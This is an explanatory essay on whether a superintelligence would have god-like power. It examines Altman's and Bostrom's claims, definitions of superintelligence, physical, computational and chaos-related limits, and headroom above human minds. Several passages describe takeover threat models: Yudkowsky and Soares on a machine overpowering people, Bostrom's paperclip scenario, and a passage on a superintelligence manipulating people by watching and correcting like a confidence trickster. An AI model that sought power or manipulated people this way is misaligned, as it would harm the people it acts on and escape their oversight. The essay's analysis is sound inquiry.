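# Whether superintelligence would have god-like power

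## The claim and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who expect one to exist think it would have god-like power. They think it would solve the open problems of physics and chemistry, and that within years or decades it would end ageing, travel to other stars, remake planets and copy human minds onto computers. Others think it would reason far better than any person but would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Speculation about god-like power goes back to the 1960s, and the head of a leading AI company now writes in the same terms.

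In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, told readers to expect, within a couple of decades, things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, quotes his examples: "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics". Altman wrote that these achievements would come incrementally and eventually be commonplace. He guessed that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though he allowed that it could take longer. Morris points out that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just short of fourteen. Counted from the essay's date, that is early 2030 to mid-2038.

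Altman returned to the theme in June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*. He suggested that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. He argues that human progress has always been held back by shortages of ideas and of the energy to act on them, and that both shortages will end in the 2030s. With plenty of each, and with good governance, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". But he admits that nobody yet knows how far beyond the human level intelligence can go, and much of the pace he expects would come from a first million humanoid robots that dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots.

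The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a stronger claim two decades earlier, with a longer list. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he thought it likely that the first superintelligence would "speedily" develop any technology that people can currently foresee. He began with molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, for which he cited Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected its applications to include very powerful computers, weapons good enough to disarm a nuclear power safely, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination. He also expected it to make possible an end to ageing and disease, fine control of human mood and motivation, the uploading of minds, the revival of people frozen in cryonic storage,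 and fully realistic virtual reality. Much of the list therefore depends on one technology that nobody has built.

Bostrom later called the end point of such development technological maturity, the condition of having nearly every capability that physics allows and that could in principle be developed. The idea appears in *Superintelligence* (2014) and in *Deep Utopia* (March 2024), his book on life in a "solved world". Skeptic magazine's list of topics for an interview about *Deep Utopia* gives a sense of the scale. It includes mind uploading, immortality, von Neumann probes, O'Neill cylinders (rotating habitats in space) and Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to collect its light).

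The concept of technological maturity includes no date for reaching it. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a related hypothesis of Bostrom's that if research and development continue, people will eventually gain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture would hold whether this took a million years or was complete by 2050. The argument uses superintelligence as a reason to expect the earlier date.

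Other writers see a threat in the same powers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. They think a strong lead in only one or two of these respects might give a machine a decisive advantage, and they point to the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Their argument requires less power than Altman's, because a machine could defeat people without having discovered all of physics. Bostrom had already described both the promise and the threat in a single paper. A superintelligence could abolish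 disease, but with a badly chosen goal it could also turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this turning point, and he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within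 thirty years. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045 and linked it to most of the feats discussed here, including uploading and the spread of intelligence through the universe.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. A quantity x that grows exponentially has a constant proportional growth rate, dx/dt = kx, and stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional rate rises with x. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², whose solution, x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research yields better AI, progress could follow a curve of this kind for a while. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) trace the application of this idea to self-improving AI back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They add that frictions in finite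 systems typically bend such curves into an S shape long before the singularity.

Good's argument was about how a machine might become very intelligent. By 2003 Bostrom had added a detailed account of what the machine would then do in the physical world, and the two claims have been made together since. But an intelligence explosion could happen without the physical changes Bostrom described.

### What counts as superintelligence

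In 2003, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves out Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was good at only one thing. It also leaves out corporations and the scientific community, which achieve what no individual could but are too loosely joined to count as an intellect. Bostrom notes, for example, that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

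In *Superintelligence* he distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading notes on the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
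- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, whatever its speed.

Today's corporations and research communities do not qualify as collective superintelligences. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and these organizations are themselves current cognitive systems.

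What the machine could plausibly do depends on which form of superintelligence a writer has in mind. A speed superintelligence would get through a century of ordinary thought in a short time, but it would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, and the wait would seem very long to it. A large collective could run thousands of lines of inquiry at once, but this helps little when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Only the quality form could produce ideas that no number of human-like thinkers would reach, and it is also the form for which nobody has an example to study.

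Google DeepMind's definition is stricter. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and reserve "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a concrete threshold, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the technology to 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off the human team could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

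With 20,000 experts, the threshold is 200,000 expert-years of work in a single year. Any system that meets this definition is, by definition, better and faster at research than any human field. This makes the rest of the argument easier to defend, but it is harder to show that such a system can exist, so sceptics have to focus on that question. Even if it can, the definition only compares it with what the experts would have achieved, and on some problems ten years of expert work achieve very little.

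Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets a lower bar and avoids the word "superintelligence". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use every interface available to a person who works online. Writers can therefore disagree about what "superintelligence" would achieve because they are imagining different machines.

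### The four premises

Whatever the definition, the route from a clever machine to a colonised galaxy runs through the same steps:

1. **Headroom.** Intelligence far above the human level is possible.
2. **Discovery.** Enough intelligence would solve the scientific problems that stand in the way.
3. **Feasibility.** The laws of physics permit the feats in question.
4. **Speed.** A superintelligence could carry the feats out quickly, in years or decades rather than centuries.

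The conclusion is that if someone builds a superintelligence, interstellar travel, terraforming, mind uploading and other such advances could soon follow. This claim is only about what the machine would be able to do, not whether it would want to do these things or whether people would let it.

Headroom alone does not show that a superintelligence would have god-like power. To link intelligence to power, Bostrom observed that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small difference in mental abilities. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. For that assumption to hold in the cases at issue, the conditions on discovery, feasibility and speed would have to be met.

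Each premise can be false while the other three are true. For example, headroom would fail if machines leveled off near the best human minds, but every feat on Bostrom's list might still be possible, and people might achieve them all through slow, cumulative work. The premise can also fail if intelligence is not a single scale with people partway up. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues for this view. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different capacities that suit different lives, so on this view "far above the human level" has no meaning until someone specifies the ability and the setting.

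Discovery would fail if the missing knowledge depended on facts that nobody has measured. If two theories agree about every observation made so far, even a brilliant mind cannot determine which is right without a new observation. A superintelligent machine would then not know how to perform the feat, even though the feat is possible.

The feasibility premise differs from the others because more intelligence cannot make a physically impossible feat possible. Discovering a complete physics might even count against the premise, since it could include proofs that some hoped-for feats are impossible. As far as anyone knows, for example, even a mind that understood relativity perfectly could not send probes faster than light.

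The speed premise is the easiest to overlook, because people readily assume that what is possible will happen soon. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and a probe travelling at a tenth of that speed would take more than forty, whoever designed it. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about construction, which takes time, energy and materials even when the design is perfect. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* applies it to the climate, where even the most intelligent system possible might need so much computation that its answer would come too late to be useful.

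Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give the conclusion 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. But a single number like this means little, because only the headroom premise has the same answer for every feat. The other three depend on the feat. Uploading a mind may require enormous discoveries in neuroscience but be quick once someone knows how, while sending a slow probe to a nearby star may require little new science but take a very long time.

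Writers differ mainly in how much of this argument they accept. Those who expect superintelligence to have nearly unlimited power accept all four premises for almost any feat that physics allows. Bostrom did so in 2003, when he wrote that the first superintelligence might be able "to bring about almost any possible outcome".

Those who expect superintelligence to have great but bounded power accept that there is room for intelligence above the human level, but doubt that it would lead to discoveries, or fast progress, in every field. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", since even a "country of geniuses" would have to wait for hardware to be built and biological experiments to run. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Genewein and colleagues also hold that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent,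 but warn that the known limits on any mind do not easily settle whether it could achieve a particular feat, such as a cure for ageing.

The remaining view, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for in 2025, is that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that AI will matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, and that change will be slow enough for societies to adapt.

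## What "god-like" would mean and which limits bind any mind

"God-like power" has an absolute sense and a relative one. In the absolute sense it means omniscience and omnipotence, as philosophers of religion define them. An omniscient being knows every true proposition and believes no false one. If omnipotence were the power to do anything at all, an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift, and there would then be something it could not do. Many philosophers therefore follow Thomas Aquinas and define omnipotence as the power to bring about whatever is logically possible. Sending a signal faster than light involves no contradiction, so an omnipotent being could do it, but as far as anyone knows no machine could. If even one law of physics binds every machine, no machine can have god-like power in the absolute sense.

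The relative sense compares one mind with another. A chimpanzee cannot work out what a vaccine is or why a road now runs through its forest, and the survival of its species depends largely on what people decide. If a superintelligence stood to people as people stand to chimpanzees, people could neither understand nor resist it. Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic fits this sense, because the technology breaks no law of nature and seems magical only to an onlooker who doesn't understand it. Failing to understand something is also different from being unable to resist it, because a proof that nobody can follow does no harm, and an army can lose to a weapon it understands.

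Even if no machine could be omnipotent, one might still be able to overpower people. People dominate chimpanzees even though they cannot outrun light or forecast the weather a month ahead. A limit on every mind counts against god-like power in the relative sense only if it lies close to the human level. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

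Two computer scientists have disagreed about how far away the limits are. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, saw no reason to think either that people are close to the limits of intelligence or that the limits are far beyond them. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits may be too distant for any machine to reach in practice. The distance varies greatly from one limit to another.

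### Google DeepMind's table of limits

Genewein and colleagues back their view that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" with a table of six kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computing takes, how fast matter can compute and how much information it can hold |
| Real time | How soon an experiment can finish, if no simulation is precise enough to replace it |
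| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how quickly and cheaply |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | What a mind can predict or control from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | Which problems a computer can solve in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Which questions any computation or proof can settle at all |

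The rows on real time and physical manipulation concern the world outside the machine. Organisms, economies and the weather change at their own pace, and a large simulation of them takes time too. Some arrangements of matter may be logically possible but physically unachievable, because no process with finite space and energy would produce them.

Ignorance would limit even a perfect reasoner. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. On average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily, no other agent earns a higher reward and no other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes. AIXI still makes mistakes, because it starts without knowing which world it is in and has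 to act to find out. Any mind can therefore learn only so much from a given amount of data, though nobody has measured how close human scientists come to that limit.

### The physical limits of computation

Erasing information costs energy. A memory cell that could be in either of two states before the erasure is in one known state afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. At temperature T, this means that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

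E = kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this bound in 1961. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the minimum for one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would use 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but still use far more than the minimum. Because the bound applies only to erasure, a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less.

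The limit on speed is even further away. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Seth Lloyd applied this to one kilogram of matter in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). If all the mass counts as energy, E = mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

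An H100 on its circuit board weighs roughly a kilogram, and it falls short of Lloyd's limit by a factor of more than 10³⁵. If each of its operations counts as a thousand elementary ones, the factor is still more than 10³². Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, which would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. But a machine could fall short of the limit by a factor of a trillion trillion and still be a hundred million times faster than the chip. The corresponding limit on memory, the Bekenstein bound, allows a kilogram of matter in a sphere ten centimetres in radius to hold up to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

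Yampolskiy is right that the physical limits on computation are too distant to matter, because money, electricity and the difficulty of making chips will constrain computing power long before physics does.

### What no computer can decide

Some questions have no general method of solution, however fast the computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

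The proof supposes that such a program, H, exists and derives a contradiction. Given any program P and any input, H reports whether P halts on that input. A second program, D, takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite of what H reports, looping forever if H reports that P halts and halting if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about D itself. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program exists.

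Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Because this is a theorem, no discovery could overturn it. It would bind any superintelligence that runs on a computer. It binds people too, unless human thought depends on physics that no computer can simulate, as Roger Penrose has proposed. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers often prove that particular programs halt.

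A cleverer mind could settle more cases than people can, and the busy beaver problem gives an idea of how many. It asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer Turing used in his proof, can run before stopping if it has a given number of states. Finding the answer requires deciding which of these machines halt. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. The answer for six is unknown. For 750 states, the answer cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent. A mind smarter than ours could make progress between those points, but to settle the 750-state case it would have to adopt new axioms, and it could not prove from the old ones that the new ones were consistent.

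AIXI is itself uncomputable. Real machines can approximate it, but nobody can build it.

### Hard problems and the claims of 2026

Many other problems have a general method that would take too long to use. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the task is to determine whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2ⁿ possible settings.

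Faster hardware helps little with numbers this large. If the whole mass of the Earth computed at Lloyd's limit, and each operation tested one setting, it could test every setting of about 275 switches in a year. Testing every setting of 300 switches would take about twenty million years.

Yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Complexity theory usually measures the worst case, the slowest input of each size, while practical formulas tend to have structure that a good program can exploit. The same is true of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an instance with 24,978 places in Sweden, where the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long,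 and by that June researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine, but for most purposes the route was just as useful before the proof.

Approximation has limits too, and Walsh argues that even a superhuman mind could not solve some classes of problem well. In a 3-SAT formula where every condition involves exactly three different switches, a random setting meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, even for formulas that some setting satisfies completely. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can check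 that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Older arguments about superintelligence rely on assumptions of this kind. Yampolskiy wrote that if complexity classes such as P and NP are separate, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and improvements will come from more hardware and "not higher intelligence". The claim about hardware does not follow, because better ideas can reduce the number of steps even if P ≠ NP. Better ideas alone produced the best methods for 3-SAT that people had found before 2026, which take about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 300 switches, that is about 2¹¹⁶ steps instead of 2³⁰⁰.

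In October 2026 a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was challenged. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. Under ETH, better algorithms might keep lowering the base of the exponential, but not below some fixed number greater than 1. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume ETH.

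On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms count the satisfying settings in a number of steps equal to 2 raised to the power

O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The ratio of this exponent to n tends to zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it falls extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and leave out the hidden constant, the ratio is about 0.97 for a million variables and about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

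The evidence against the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is strong, though outside experts have not certified the result. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have warned that their participation does not certify the proof. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another argument against ETH on 25 November, and in early December Eurasia Review still described the companies' results as claims. Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false.

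Nobody can use the new algorithms to solve real problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the proven bound for Anthropic's method beats the best earlier methods. After several improvements, the estimated number of variables for general 3-SAT was 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. That number has about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Majdoddin, who wrote the preprint with Claude models, also argues that no algorithm of the same general design could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation would have "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

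The consequences for theory are larger, but researchers disagree about how large. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, thought that about fifty of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues find that many of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form if we assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0 and is compatible with the new algorithms. They also discuss weaker hypotheses to use in case this one fails.

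Some problems have become easier. In Cluster Editing, the task is to decide whether k changes to a network's links can split it into separate, fully connected groups. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the running time of any algorithm for this problem had to grow exponentially with k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses the new results to give an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports no such algorithm for a range of problems whose solutions must form a connected network, because the obvious translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

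A month later, on 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that pointed in the opposite direction. Both concluded that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns formulas such as the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody has found a fast general method for the permanent. If the proofs are right, no such method exists, at least among those that only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed an external check by three separate verification programs, but found no public record of a full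 review by mathematicians. The result would leave P versus NP open. It also wouldn't rule out good approximations, which computers can already find efficiently for the permanent of any table without negative numbers.

Yampolskiy also suggested that machines could avoid most complexity limits by switching to another kind of computing, such as quantum computing. This now looks less promising. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on 6 November. The result implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than classical ones on problems without special structure, when speed is measured by how many times the computer consults its input. The proof has been checked in Lean but not peer-reviewed.

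A conjectured limit is therefore weaker evidence of what a superintelligence can't do than a proven one. ETH described what the best methods could do, and an AI system appears to have found a better one. But the improvement is so small that it gives little reason to expect cleverness to make every hard problem easy.

### Chaos and prediction

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and to which the future would be as plain as the past. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts this out of reach. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast begins with an error δ, then after a time t the error is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the system's rate of error growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ and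 solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast horizon only a little. Suppose λ is 1 per day and the initial error is a thousand times smaller than the tolerable error. The horizon is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9 days, and each further thousandfold improvement in measurement adds another 6.9 days. A forecaster would need an initial error about 10¹⁵⁸ times smaller than the tolerable one to forecast a year ahead, and no possible instrument could achieve that. Real weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson.

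In a companion piece for AI Impacts, the research group that published the investigation, Heninger argued that even someone who knew a pinball's starting position to within the width of an atom could not predict its path beyond about a dozen bounces. If each bounce multiplies the error by about five, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces, enough to determine whether the ball hits the next pin. For an 80-gram ball, quantum uncertainty would in principle allow a measurement about ten million times finer, but that would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

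Here the limit is close to the human level, as Walsh thought it might be, so a superintelligence could forecast only somewhat further ahead than people can. It might do much better with averages. Climatologists can say how often it rains in London in a given month, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

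A good reply to the pinball argument is that an agent may be able to control a system it cannot predict. A skilled player watches the ball, catches it on a flipper and aims again, so the error never has time to grow and there is no need to calculate twelve bounces ahead. An agent that could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to correct a fivefold error, which takes about log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits of new information per bounce. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that chaos can even make control easier. Because small pushes have large effects, a well-timed series of them can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern.

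The reply matters most for human behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, and that this might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They also say that nobody yet knows how far chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole. But a manipulator does not need to predict everything its victim will do. Confidence tricksters watch how the victim responds and change their story. Chaos would protect people much better against a plan that had to run for years with no chance to observe and correct it.

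## How far above human intelligence a machine could go

The laws of physics allow computers vastly faster than today's, but a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. The case that machines could far exceed human intelligence therefore starts with the biological constraints on brains, which a machine would not have.

### What holds brains back

Neurons are slow. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put their peak firing rate at about 200 times a second, and If Anyone Builds It puts it at about a hundred. The transistors in an ordinary chip switch billions of times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion operations a second, the chip would still outpace the neuron by a factor of

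10⁹ / (10³ × 10²) = 10⁴

A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a person's would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what is physically possible, not as a forecast. It covers only the steps that must happen in sequence and leaves out the hardware needed to run tens of billions of neurons in parallel. It also assumes that someone knows which operations to perform. Today's language models typically write tens or hundreds of words a second, which is faster than human speech by a factor much closer to a hundred than to ten thousand.

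Biology constrains human intelligence in more ways than speed. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, adds that the birth canal limits head size, brain cells use a lot of energy, and larger brains have to give up more of their volume to wiring. These constraints are unrelated to how useful further intelligence would be. If extra intelligence stops being useful at some point, Sotala sees no obvious reason why that point should coincide with the limit set by human biology. He also cites Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability do not always require enormous gains in hardware.

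Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds, and acting as fast as the attached equipment permits |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or following more lines of thought at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind than a person can, and memorising large parts of the internet |
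| Substrate independence | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while still running |
| Lossless replication | Making exact copies that include everything the original has learned |
| Sharing of experience | Learning from what other copies have seen and done |

Neural networks can be copied and can share what they learn, and humans have no close equivalent to either. A surgeon has to train for years, however many good surgeons there already are. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers, so if a thousand identical copies work on different cases, their operators can average the adjustments and apply the result to every copy.

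The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Effective computing power therefore grows 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would make it possible to run ten billion AI instances for every one that can run today, which is more instances than there are people. They stress how uncertain this is. If spending stopped growing, they would still expect the cost of a fixed workload to fall to about a quarter each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

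But running more copies of a system does not make any of them more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) saw no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the quality of the result. He was also cautious about speed, since faster thinking adds no new observations. The hardware comparison is therefore good evidence for speed and collective superintelligence but weaker evidence for quality superintelligence, because human minds differ from dogs' minds in more than speed.

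### A scale whose top nobody can compute

Human IQ tests are of little use for comparing a person with a machine that can memorise the answers. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent. After surveying about seventy definitions, they described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They developed the idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where the score of an agent π is

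Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, each a world together with a task. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from zero to one. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The weights add up to no more than one, so every score lies between zero and one.

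AIXI, the ideal agent that no other agent can beat on average, has the highest possible score. At each step, it compares the expected reward of every possible plan. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, a computer would have to know which of the shorter candidates eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The scale has a definite top, but no real machine can reach it, and nobody can determine exactly how far below it a person is.

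Hutter used board games to explain what an upper limit on intelligence would mean. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player could learn the perfect strategy, and more intelligence would not help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is far beyond any practical computer, so players can keep getting better without reaching it. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the upper limit of general intelligence, but he could not rule it out. He added that even a tiny difference in intelligence score near the limit might decide who wins a competition.

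The measure gives "more intelligent than any person" a precise meaning that does not depend on human tests, but it is much less informative about real machines. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force need rapidly growing computing power for each equal step up the scale, according to Genewein and colleagues, and the theory has not driven modern AI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also disputes the measure's weights, rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, that Legg and Hutter use to justify them. Because the sum covers every computable environment, an agent could also gain points on tasks that nobody will ever care about.

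### The room above human experts

Research on human expertise offers a more practical way to look for room for improvement on human intelligence. According to Sotala, experts build up a store of mental patterns, which they use to recognize what matters in a situation and simulate what might happen next. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that these simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps. A computer model, by contrast, can have tens of thousands of variables.

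Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events. The project used the Brier score, on which zero is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" gets 0.5. At the end of the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 65 per cent. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57 per cent. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to about 81 per cent. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

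The superforecasters had ordinary human brains and mostly no special knowledge of the subjects, so the typical forecaster was clearly a long way from the limit. It is harder to say how far the superforecasters were from it. Political forecasts become little better than chance three to five years ahead, and a machine may not be able to make them much more accurate. The superforecasters also didn't seem to consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala thinks this suggests that a modest gain in capacity could bring a large gain in accuracy, but it could also mean that considering thousands of extra variables would add little.

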